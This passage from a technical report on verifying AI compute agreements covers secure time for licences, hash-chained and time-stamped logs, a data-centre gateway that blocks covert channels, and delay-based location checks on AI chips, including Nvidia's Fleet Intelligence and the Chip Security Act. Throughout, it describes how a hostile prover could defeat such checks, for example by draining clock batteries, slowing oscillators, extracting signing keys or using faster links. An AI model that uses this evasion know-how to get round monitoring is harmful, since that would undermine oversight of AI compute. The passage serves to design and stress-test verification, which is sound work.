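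Thales says the virtual clock gives less control than a real-time clock, and Thales' *V-Clock Module* presents it as an option for companies that don't want to supply keys with a real-time clock. Thales' product page *Sentinel HL Time* describes the key with a built-in clock as "tamper proof", which is a marketing claim, not a test result. When the key's battery runs out, it stops accepting time-based licences unless the software company has chosen in advance to let it fall back to the virtual clock so that customers can keep working. If that fallback is enabled, a hostile owner could get the weaker clock by draining the battery.

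The hardware keys for CodeMeter, another licensing system, try by default to check the time with a server over the internet, according to Rockwell Automation's *Change the default CodeMeter configuration*. Rockwell recommends changing this setting on computers that are always offline, because the attempts slow them down. Lambda Research's support page *license failure system time between computer and cmcontainer differs by too much* explains that the software compares the computer's time with the last verified time. If the computer can't reach a time server, the protected program may not start.

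A determined customer may be able to bypass a licence check without attacking the clock. Kumar and colleagues describe attacks that run a program on a simulated processor and change the outcome of its licence check, so the program continues as if the licence were valid. Their defence moves the licence check and essential parts of the program into a protected area that works only with a valid licence. Petrie's security blocks apply the same principle in hardware by having the circuits that check the licence also control operations the chip needs.

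## Can log entries be dated without trusting the device's clock?

A verification log might contain the entry "run 14 started at 10:20 on 3 March". The device takes that time from its own clock, which the prover may have tampered with. The verifier can still work out roughly when the device wrote the entry, using evidence that doesn't involve the clock. A dated entry combines three claims:

- **Order:** this entry came before that one.
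- **Latest date:** this entry existed by a certain time.
- **Earliest date:** this entry did not exist before a certain time.

A device can prove order on its own. For the other two claims, it needs something from outside.

### Order without dates

To prove order, the device includes a hash of the log so far in each new entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

H is the hash function, and hₙ is the fingerprint of the log up to entry n. If somebody alters, removes or inserts an entry, every fingerprint from that point on changes. The device needed h₅ to write entry 6, so entry 6 must have come after entry 5.

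This calculation does not depend on the date, so a device whose clock is a month slow produces a valid chain in which every date is a month early. A prover who had extracted the device's signing key could write a year's log in an afternoon, because an ordinary computer can calculate a million hashes in about a second.

### Dates from outside

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) considered people, such as inventors, who may need to prove when they had an idea. An inventor sends a hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never receives the document itself, but its signature proves that the document existed by that date.

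A dishonest timestamping service could sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta link all the customers' requests in one chain. Each certificate contains a sequence number, the time, the customer's number, the hash of the document and information from the previous certificate. The service can't give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to include information from requests that have not yet arrived. It can't backdate a document, because it has already issued the certificates that should refer to it. A customer and a dishonest service could still invent a chain together, but it would have to be long enough to satisfy the most suspicious challenger.

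Their other scheme needs no central service. The document's own hash selects k witnesses from a public list, and each of them signs the hash and the time. If a fraction ε of the people on the list are dishonest, a forger has to try about

(1/ε)ᵏ

hashes before one selects only dishonest witnesses. With half the list dishonest and 100 witnesses, that is about 10³⁰ attempts. This could suit an agreement among many states with many independent witnesses, but not one between two rivals.

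Time-stamps today are usually simple signed certificates. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out an Internet standard for them, known as RFC 3161. The time-stamping authority signs the document's hash together with the time, a serial number and, optionally, the accuracy of the time. If a certificate is marked 10:00:00 with an accuracy of one second, the authority created it between 09:59:59 and 10:00:01. The order of two such certificates is certain only if their times differ by more than two seconds or the authority guarantees that its times are always in order.

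An RFC 3161 certificate shows the latest date a document could have been written but not the earliest, because the writer could have written it years before sending the hash. Proving an earliest date requires the document to contain something nobody could have known before then, such as a random number the verifier has just published.

### A log with hourly exchanges

The verifier can supply both limits. The following example applies these methods to a verification log. Its rules and figures are derivations, not published findings. It assumes that the verifier's clock is right and the device's key is safe.

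1. At 10:00, the verifier publishes a random value, A.
2. The device adds A to its log and continues to write entries.
3. At 11:00, the device sends the verifier the latest hash. The verifier returns a signed receipt with the time and publishes a new random value, B.

Suppose the entry for run 14 comes after A in the chain and before the hash that the device sent at 11:00. The device must have written the entry after 10:00, because nobody knew A before then, and by 11:00, because the verifier then had a hash that depended on the entry.

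Any time within the hour remains possible. If the device wrote the entry at 10:05 and its clock showed 10:55, nothing would contradict that date. A date of 09:55 or 11:05 would conflict with the evidence. The verifier can also tell that the clock went backwards if one entry is dated 10:50 and the next 10:20, but not which time is wrong.

The same evidence limits errors in duration. If a run starts in one hourly window and ends in the window n hours later, it lasted between n − 1 and n + 1 hours. A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours, so the error is at most 0.05 per cent. A clock that ran ten per cent slow would record 81 days, and the verifier would see the discrepancy.

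Delay attacks widen the window in which an entry could have been written, but they can't make either limit false. If the prover holds back A until 10:40, the entries from the first 40 minutes contain only the value from 09:00, so their earliest possible date is 09:00 instead of 10:00. If the prover holds the 11:00 hash until noon, the receipt is dated noon, and that becomes the latest possible date. A connection that fails for three days leaves a window of at least three days, so an agreement would need a rule for missing exchanges. It could, for example, treat the chips' full capacity during the gap as unexplained.

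The verifier could shorten the window by exchanging messages more often. A hash and a receipt take only a few hundred bytes, so an exchange every minute would use little bandwidth. As the interval gets shorter, network delays account for more of the remaining uncertainty.

The prover also needs protection from a dishonest verifier. The prover can check the time on each receipt on arrival and keep the receipt, so the verifier can't later deny having received the hash. The verifier should publish its random values where other states can see them, so that it can't claim in a dispute that it released a value on a different day.

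### The entry and the event

These limits apply to the entry, not directly to the event it describes. A person could write at 10:30 about a training run that started at 08:00, or one that has not started yet. Haber and Stornetta similarly point out that if time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating.

They suggest making the time-stamp part of the event itself. For example, a telephone exchange could require information from the previous call before it connects the next one, and pass on information from that call when it ends. Each call's position in the chain then sets an earliest and a latest possible date for it. A verification device could likewise block each job until it had written the job's opening entry, and block the next job until it had written the closing entry.

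The device no longer has to track the date, but it still has to detect jobs correctly, write the entries promptly and protect its key. If the prover extracted the key, it could prepare two versions of an hour's log and decide just before 11:00 which to submit. After that, the verifier's receipt would commit the prover to the submitted version.

Haber and Stornetta also recommend that companies timestamp all their documents routinely, so that by the time anyone discovers which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them. This helps less against a state that plans a violation, because the state knows from the start which entries it will want to falsify. But routine timestamping would prevent the state from rewriting an old log after learning which entries the verifier intends to check.

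### Keeping the evidence valid

An agreement might last for decades. If someone breaks the hash function used in the receipts during that time, every date that depends on it will be open to question. Haber and Stornetta therefore suggest timestamping old receipts again with a newer method before the old one fails.

A stolen signing key causes similar damage. Adams and colleagues say that nobody can then trust any certificate signed with that key, although a complete record of genuine certificates may help to identify forgeries. Another remedy is to get certificates from two authorities, and the prover and verifier could use a neutral state as the second.

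Publishing hashes widely would make the log's dates rely less on signing keys. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* describes a scheme whose security depends on one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values. If many states kept a copy of each day's final hash, someone who stole the verifier's signing key could not insert an entry into an old log.

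### A gateway that leaves the dates to others

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose sends its evidence out continuously instead of once an hour. It handles all traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world, in four stages:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet that could carry hidden messages, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry messages either.
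2. A processor that the verifier relies on calculates a hash over a group of packets.
3. A second timing stage, controlled by the prover, releases the hashes. This prevents the hash processor from secretly signalling to the verifier through their timing.
4. A passive splitter sends the same light to both parties, who date the hashes with their own clocks.

The prover stores the original traffic. The verifier can later choose a hash and require the prover to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the prover has misreported 0.1 per cent of records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

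The gateway doesn't need a calendar clock, a backup battery for it or a procedure for setting the date. It does need a timer to release packets on schedule, but that timer measures fractions of a second. The two parties receive each hash at almost the same moment. If the verifier's fibre is 1,000 km longer, its copy arrives about five milliseconds later.

Buffering makes the dates slightly less precise. Cankaya and colleagues use a window of 10 milliseconds in one estimate and mention 10 to 100 milliseconds of variation from re-timing. A hash may therefore arrive about a tenth of a second after the traffic it describes, which matters little for a training run that lasts weeks.

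The prover's timing stage could hold the hashes for much longer. A sudden delay would leave a gap that the verifier could see, but a constant one-hour delay from the first day would leave no gap. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the hash processor monitors this stage's output for tampering. It could also detect late hashes this way if it had a reliable short-term timer, though this extra check is an inference from their design.

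The amount of traffic each hash covers also affects precision. Cankaya and colleagues give two extremes, one hash for every network frame (a small unit of data) and one for a month of traffic. A monthly hash can't date anything within the month. They estimate that hashing every frame would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year for 100,000 AI chips sending one word fragment per frame.

One hash per second would need only about one gigabyte of storage a year. But to check one hash, the secure facility might have to repeat a second's work by all 100,000 chips, or about 28 chip-hours at the original speed. With smaller groups, dates are more precise and checks take less computation, but the hashes need more storage.

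The hashes show when traffic crossed the data centre's boundary, not when the chips produced the data. An undeclared run that sent nothing out would not appear in them. Cankaya and colleagues recommend other checks for hidden computing inside the data centre. They also assume physical monitoring that prevents the prover from using another connection.

Nobody has validated the complete design in practice. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than the 100-gigabit links they have in mind. They note that other researchers and companies have built the main components, including devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits a second. Those components make the speed plausible, but a hostile prover would also look for weaknesses in how they work together.

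### How precise do the dates need to be?

Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Dating log entries to the hour is precise enough for much of that work, but not for every comparison. The table gives inferred requirements for four checks.

| Check | Precision needed | Are hourly exchanges enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a run lasted 90 days as declared | About a day | Yes |
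| Whether a run started before the agreement took effect | Before or after one moment | Yes, with an exchange at that moment |
| Which of two ten-minute jobs ran at 10:15 | Minutes | No, but exchanges every minute would be |
| Whether a rise in power use coincided with a burst of network traffic | A second or less | No |

For the second check, the agreement could treat any entry that has no receipt by the deadline as written after the deadline. The prover would then gain nothing by delaying the exchange.

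A prover also can't hide much from compute accounting, which compares the chips' total capacity with their declared work, by giving false times within an hour. If a chip's declared work fills only 50 minutes of an hour, the other ten minutes are unexplained, whatever times the prover gives within that hour.

Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre has done. The verifier can compare the electricity used in an hour with the work declared for that hour, so dates accurate to the hour are enough. Matching individual events requires more precise dates. Suppose power use rises every two seconds, and the verifier wants to know which burst of network traffic caused each rise. An hour contains 1,800 such rises, so the verifier can't match each one to a burst using a log dated only to the hour.

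A verifier can match readings from two sensors in time without a trusted calendar clock on the device. The sensors can send their readings out immediately, so that the verifier dates both sets with its own clock. Alternatively, one device can record both sensors using the same local clock. If that clock has a false date or runs fast, both records shift or stretch equally, so events that happened together still appear together.

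If each sensor has its own clock, the prover can shift one sensor's record relative to another's. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by less than a tenth of a second in an hour, so clocks that nobody had tampered with would stay close enough if the verifier corrected them every hour. But if the prover deliberately changed a clock, two sensor records could be minutes out of step and still fit between the same hourly exchanges.

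### Clock rules in European trading law

Financial regulators also have to reconstruct events from records kept by companies that may want to hide something. Cankaya and colleagues cite trading networks as a precedent for their gateway and note that the German stock exchange uses dozens of network taps that timestamp traffic precisely.

Under MiFID II, the European Union's law on financial markets, the clock rules were in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017), also known as RTS 25. Trading companies had to synchronise their clocks with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference. The permitted error depended on the type of trading:

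| Activity | Largest permitted difference from UTC |
|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
| Trading by voice, negotiated trades, and quotes that need a human response | 1 second |
| Other trading | 1 millisecond |

The Commission accepted one-second precision for human trading partly because people take time to agree a trade and record it, so a more precise time would not make the record more meaningful. Similarly, if a device writes an AI log entry several minutes after a job starts, dating the entry to the microsecond adds nothing.

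RTS 25 also required traceability to UTC. Companies had to document how their system worked, identify the exact point at which it applied a timestamp, and show that this point stayed the same. They had to review their compliance at least once a year.

Replacement rules took effect on 2 March 2026, according to *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. They keep the traceability requirement and the one-second limit for human trading, and are set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025). They also extend clock synchronisation to companies that publish or combine trading data, most of which must keep their clocks within one millisecond of UTC.

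An AI agreement could copy the traceability rule. For instance, both parties to the gateway would need to know whether they date a hash when its light arrives or after their equipment has processed it. But the trading rules rely on companies to keep their own clocks and review their own systems. Regulators can compare records from several companies and have legal powers over all of them. A verifier has no such powers over a rival state, so it needs its own record of when the evidence arrived.

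### Cameras in nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It leaves cameras in nuclear facilities between inspections. Like a verification device, these cameras sit in a building that the inspected party controls. Their housings reveal tampering, and batteries keep them running through power cuts.

If the connection fails, a camera can store its images until inspectors collect them. If a power cut outlasts the battery, recording stops. The agency then cannot be sure that nobody moved material during the gap, and it may have to measure the material again.

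An AI verifier would find such a gap harder to repair, because nuclear material can still be measured after a power cut, while a finished training run may leave only records that the prover controls. Hourly exchanges would show when the gap began and ended, to within about an hour at each end, but not what the chips did in between.

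## Whose clock matters in a delay-based location check?

Rate limits, licence expiry and most log dates can tolerate timing errors of minutes or hours, but a location check needs much finer timing because light travels 300 km in a millisecond. The clock that has to be this precise usually belongs to the verifier.

A delay-based location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, which limits how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that this is the most promising method for AI chips. GPS can place a receiver to within a few metres, but its signals are easy to fake. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based checks at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, which is often enough to tell which country a chip is in.

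### From a round trip to a distance

In the basic check, a landmark (a server at a known place) sends the chip a nonce and measures the time until the signed reply arrives.

Suppose the round trip takes R and the chip needs at least p to produce the signature. The signals then spent at most R − p travelling, and they covered the distance twice, so

distance ≤ v × (R − p) / 2

Here v is the fastest speed at which the signals could have travelled. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, each millisecond of round-trip travel allows a distance of up to 150 km. In ordinary glass fibre, where light is slower, the limit is about 100 km.

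A cautious verifier should use the speed of light in a vacuum, even if the data centre has an ordinary fibre connection. A prover could build a radio link along the route, and radio signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed. If the verifier assumed the speed of light in fibre, a chip nearly 1,500 km away could pass as one within 1,000 km.

The verifier should be just as careful with p, because every millisecond it wrongly subtracts lowers the calculated limit on the chip's distance by 150 km. It should subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature, or zero if it doesn't know that time, which gives a looser limit that is still true.

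The prover can add any amount of delay, for example by holding the reply or sending it by a longer route, but this can only make the chip look farther away. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one is inconclusive because the chip may be far away or just behind a congested router.

How useful this is depends on geography. Suppose the United States wants to check that a chip sold to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur is not in China. A round trip of 12 milliseconds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would rule out the island of Hainan, roughly 1,900 km away, and the Chinese mainland. With a landmark in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within 0.9 milliseconds.

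### What the landmark has to get right

The landmark's clock only has to run at the right speed for the few milliseconds of the exchange, and doesn't have to show the right date. With an ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million, the error in a 10-millisecond round trip would be 0.2 microseconds, or about 30 metres of distance. But if somebody made the clock run at half speed, the maximum distance calculated for every chip would be half what it should be. The prover must therefore have no access to the landmark. The verifier must also have the landmark's correct location.

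The chip doesn't need a clock for this exchange, but it must sign the nonce. In *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation*, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2017) found that without an integrity check on replies, adversaries could misstate their location by over 15,000 km, and in some cases appear within 100 km of the place they intended. With a signed nonce, the prover can't alter the reply or prepare it in advance.

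### Where the chip's clock comes back

Some versions of the check rely on the chip's clock. The examples below are calculations that assume the prover can tamper with that clock.

A chip might report its own processing time so that the landmark can subtract it. If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds and signing takes four, the remaining eight limit the chip's distance from the landmark to 1,200 km. If the chip's clock runs 50 per cent fast, the chip reports six milliseconds of signing, and the limit falls to 900 km. The verifier can avoid this error by ignoring the report and subtracting a fixed minimum measured on its own chips.

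Measuring a one-way delay also requires a clock in the chip. The landmark writes the sending time in a message, and the chip records when the message arrives. A message to a chip 1,500 km away takes at least five milliseconds. If the chip's clock is four milliseconds behind, a five-millisecond delay appears to be one millisecond, and the chip appears to be 300 km away. A second oscillator would not reveal the error, because the clock runs at the correct speed.

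In IAPS's simplified account of the method, the chip sends a message containing the current time. If the landmark relied on that time, a chip whose clock was ahead would seem closer than it is. IAPS adds that either side could start the exchange, and a landmark that starts it can use its own clock for both readings. *CPV*, a 2015 paper by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot on checking where internet users are, rejects the usual one-way methods for the same reason. They rely on the user's device to synchronise its clock and report the delays it sees, which a dishonest user can exploit.

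A chip could also measure the round trip itself in order to enforce a boundary. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. In one possible design, the chip sends a nonce to a landmark, times the signed reply, and refuses to compute unless the result puts it within 1,000 km. If the true round trip is 10 milliseconds, the limit is

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

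and the chip stops. If its clock runs at half speed, the same round trip reads as five milliseconds. The limit falls to 750 km, and the chip keeps working although it may be 1,500 km away.

Small errors matter much less. A clock that is one per cent slow changes the 1,500 km limit by 15 km, and one that is 15 per cent slow, as the TPM specification allows, reduces it to 1,275 km. A second oscillator would detect a clock running at half speed, so this design needs a reliable short-term timer but not the date.

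The landmark could also time the reply. If the signed reply arrives quickly enough, the landmark sends the chip a signed usage allowance, and the chip runs until the allowance is used up. The prover could pass the check in Kuala Lumpur and then move the chip. But if the chip clears its allowance whenever it loses power, as Petrie's security blocks do, the prover would have to keep it switched on throughout the journey to preserve the allowance. This combination is an inference from the two designs.

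### How long does a chip take to sign?

If signing takes much longer than the signal's journey, small changes in signing time can hide large distances. Suppose a chip normally takes 30 milliseconds to sign and the landmark subtracts all of it. A prover that got the signature in 20 milliseconds could be 1,500 km farther away than it appears. If the landmark subtracts nothing, the signing time alone adds 4,500 km to the maximum possible distance, far too much for a landmark in Kuala Lumpur to rule out that the chip is in China.

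In Hamidy and colleagues' tests, even the quickest TPM readings took about thirty milliseconds on average, so that figure is not extreme for security hardware. An AI chip may sign much faster, but a verifier would need measurements from the exact chip model, including the shortest signing times and how much they vary.

Cryptographers found a way to keep the signature out of the timing more than thirty years ago. Stefan Brands and David Chaum described it in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). They were concerned with an impostor who relays messages between two honest parties, so that a distant person seems to be in the room. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

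1. The party proving its distance picks a series of secret random bits and sends a commitment, a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The other party sends one random bit. The first party immediately replies with 0 if it matches its own next bit and 1 if it doesn't. They repeat this many times, and the other party times every reply.
3. Afterwards, the first party reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

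A party that is too far away has to reply before the challenge reaches it, so it must guess. Each guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right, so the chance of getting 20 right in a row is about one in a million. The timed step only compares two bits, which a suitable circuit can do in nanoseconds. The signature is not part of the timed step, so it can be slow.

An AI chip would need a fast path from its network connection to the circuit that compares the bits. Passing the reply through the server's operating system would add delay. The secret bits would also have to stay in the chip until the timing was over, because a helper beside the landmark who knew them could answer for the chip.

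### Real networks are slower than light

Internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. Abdou and colleagues cite an estimate that data typically crosses the internet at 4/9 of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 133,000 km a second. The table uses this speed for a chip 500 km from a landmark and leaves out processing time.

| Route | Round trip | Distance limit at the vacuum speed |
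|---|---|---|
| Straight radio link | 3.3 milliseconds | 500 km |
| Straight fibre | 5 milliseconds | 750 km |
| Typical internet route | 7.5 milliseconds | 1,125 km |

An honest chip therefore appears more than twice as far away as it is. This does not matter in the Kuala Lumpur example, because 1,125 km is still much less than the distance to Hainan. For a data centre close to a border, this overestimate could make the check useless.

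Delays also vary. Abdou and colleagues report that Landa's team analysed 19 million round trips, and that the team's delay estimates could be wrong by about 22 milliseconds even when the distance, the countries and part of the internet addresses were known. In that time, light can travel to a point 3,300 km away and back. The landmark can reduce the problem by repeating the check and keeping the shortest round trip, because congestion only adds delay.

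A distance limit that assumes the typical internet speed can be too tight, because an adversary may have a faster connection. For a round trip of nine milliseconds, that limit would be 600 km. IAPS warns that an adversary could avoid congestion and indirect routes by using dark fibre, unused cable that a company can lease for itself. A signal in a straight dark fibre could travel 900 km and back in nine milliseconds, which is beyond the 600 km limit but within the 1,350 km limit calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum.

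### Checking a claimed location with triangles

Abdou and colleagues' method, Client Presence Verification, tries to learn more about a user's location from real delays without trusting the user's device. Three landmarks form a large triangle around the place where the user claims to be. The method estimates the delays between the landmarks and from each landmark to the user, and treats each delay as a length. Lines from the user to the landmarks form three smaller triangles, whose areas add up to the area of the large triangle if the user is inside it and to more if the user is outside.

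The landmarks repeat this many times and accept the claim if enough rounds agree, within a margin for error. They use the faster direction on each link, because congestion has probably affected it less. Only the relative lengths matter, so congestion that slows all six links equally makes no difference. A user who adds delay generally makes the areas larger or produces lengths that can't form a triangle, so the round fails.

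Abdou and colleagues tested the method on PlanetLab, a research network, using computers in the United States and Canada. It rejected 1,749 (97 per cent) of the 1,803 false claims from users more than 200 km from where they said they were. The smallest region it could verify was a triangle with about the same area as a circle of 400 km radius.

These results are encouraging for coarse checks, but they don't apply directly to chips held by a state. The adversary in the study is a person with a laptop or phone who can use proxies, install any software and manipulate delays. A state could also lease faster links than the landmarks have to one another, which would make a distant chip look closer to all three. Chips in one building share a connection, so they would probably pass or fail together, and a verifier could not count on catching 97 per cent of a smuggled shipment.

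### A nearby key is not a nearby chip

Every version of the check locates only the secret signing key. A prover who extracts the key can put it in a small computer beside the landmark and run the AI chip anywhere. A chip with a separate signing component has the same weakness, because the prover could leave that component in Kuala Lumpur and move the processors elsewhere. In both cases the landmark would correctly measure a short round trip to the real key, so a better clock would not expose the deception.

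The check does detect a simple relay. If a computer beside the landmark has to forward each nonce to a distant chip and wait for the signature, the reply takes measurably longer.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel note that adversaries with physical access may be able to extract stored keys from GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. They propose to identify each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead, the small physical differences between it and other chips of the same model. In what they call "small-scale tests", their method recognised the same GPU again with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

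A small test can't show how often two chips look alike in a large fleet. Suppose any two chips have a one in 10,000 chance of matching. A test of 20 chips has 190 pairs and would probably find no match. Among 100,000 chips, each would match about ten others.

The fingerprint also has to be part of the timed exchange, or at least tied to it. Otherwise a prover could answer quickly with one device and supply the fingerprint later from another. The fingerprint must depend on the nonce, so that the prover can't record it once and replay it. Temperature and age may change a chip's behaviour, which could cause an honest operator's chip to fail the check.

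IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips, which it thinks would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has built software to locate them. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the company first demonstrated it privately as an optional update. An Nvidia official said the software estimated a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia.

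That description matches Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in December 2025. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

In a technical post, NVIDIA explains how Fleet Intelligence verifies a chip's integrity. A program on the customer's server collects measurements of the GPU's configuration, which the GPU signs with a key rooted in its own hardware. NVIDIA's service compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand. The signed check works on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Customers can monitor the older Hopper chips but can't get the check for them.

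The post doesn't mention using delays to estimate location, and it gives no signing times. A signature shows that a genuine GPU replied but not where the GPU is, so to locate it, the service would have to time the reply or use other evidence. The program also runs on the customer's own server, where a dishonest customer could alter any location data that the GPU hasn't signed.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export control programmes. It will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that customers can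 "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Nvidia's service assesses location from server data and communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how audits will check location. It is therefore unclear whether Nvidia uses the speed of light to calculate a strict limit on distance or estimates distance from typical delays. A faster link could distort such an estimate.

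### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The original bill gave the industry 180 days after enactment to comply, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. It does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and it lets the Commerce Department waive some rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows a mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one such as "periodic on-site audits", and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman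 objects that a company could move its chips before an inspection if it knew the date, so inspections should be random. She says she has no legal experience and did not research the bill deeply, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise.

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

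The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account, which MIT Technology Review first reported.

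There is better evidence than Foster's recollection. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia has since made its own location software compulsory for some customers. Both make it hard to argue that companies can't measure the delays, though neither shows that the check would withstand a determined attacker.

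Critics of the original deadline argued that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Petrie replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that companies could introduce the checks in as little as six months. The six-month estimate is more plausible if the landmark does the timing, because existing chips then don't need a new clock.

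IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers could reduce this, but the verifier would then have to trust the cloud company about where its servers are. Infobae reports that in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found location signals to be the cheapest of the bill's options.

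Nvidia worries that tracking would make foreign customers distrust its chips. China's internet regulator has already asked whether such features could act as back doors, which Nvidia denies. Supporters reply that a delay-based check reveals only an approximate location and none of the data the chip is processing. The check also doesn't require a remote off-switch. These limits may not reassure a customer whose government expects more controls.

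Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a law next year requiring every advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. This would go further than the Chip Security Act, which would let officials locate a smuggled chip but not switch it off.

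## Which design asks for the least trust between rival states?

A device that has to limit computing and let licences expire can handle time in three main ways:

- In the calendar-clock design, the device keeps the date itself for years.
- In the timer design, the date arrives in signed messages from outside. A short-term timer rejects late messages and stops the AI chip if the next message doesn't arrive within, say, an hour.
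- In the allowance design, signed messages also supply the date, but the device has no timer. Each message permits a certain number of operations, and the chip stops when it has used them up.

The table shows what each design needs in the trusted base. It is a derivation from how the designs work, not a published finding.

| Part | Calendar clock | Timer | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | Accurate to about one per cent for months | Roughly right for up to an hour | Not needed for timekeeping |
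| Battery | Keeps the date through power cuts | Not needed | Not needed |
| Sensors | Detect heat, odd voltages, a changed clock rate and a dead battery | A second oscillator detects large slowdowns | Not needed for timekeeping |
| Signature checking | For licences and date corrections | For every time message | For every time message |
| Random numbers | For date corrections | For every request | For every request |
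| Protected memory | The date, a record of any stop, and used licences | The signer's public key, plus current values while the power is on | The same, plus the remaining allowance |
| Operation counter | For rate limits | For rate limits | For rate limits and expiry |
| Network code | Reads occasional corrections | Reads short messages | Reads short messages |
| What inspectors should check most closely | The clock's rate, the battery circuit and the way the date is set | Random numbers, signature checks and large timer faults | Random numbers, signature checks and the operation counter |

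The timer and allowance designs mostly use parts the device needs anyway. Petrie and Aarne want their Guarantee Processor to have a secure random number generator and public-key cryptography for checking updates and signing its results. Petrie's off-switch blocks already check signed licences and generate nonces, so the allowance design would add very little to them.

An enclosure that disables the chip when somebody opens it usually needs its own power, but Petrie and Aarne think one that only reveals tampering probably doesn't. With the second kind, a battery might be there only for the clock.

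Most of the network code can stay outside the trusted base. The prover's own server can carry the messages, because an altered message will fail the signature check and a lost one has the same effect as a cut cable. The device only has to read messages of a fixed length. If each message consists of a 32-byte nonce, an 8-byte time and a 64-byte signature, for example, the device can reject anything that isn't 104 bytes long.

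### Fifty lines of code and a hardware timer

One recent system gives an idea of how much software timekeeping needs. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, describe Keyfort, a toolkit for protected programs in cars and other connected devices. It runs on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. Keyfort adds about 750 lines to the trusted code:

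| Function | Added lines |
|---|---|
| Trusted time | 50 |
| Protection against restoring old data | 160 |
| Updating programs and moving them between devices | 540 |

The 50 lines mainly measure how long a protected program has been running. A carmaker could use this to charge for a feature by the hour, for example. Each time the processor leaves the program, Keyfort calculates

new total = old total + (timer reading now − timer reading on entry)

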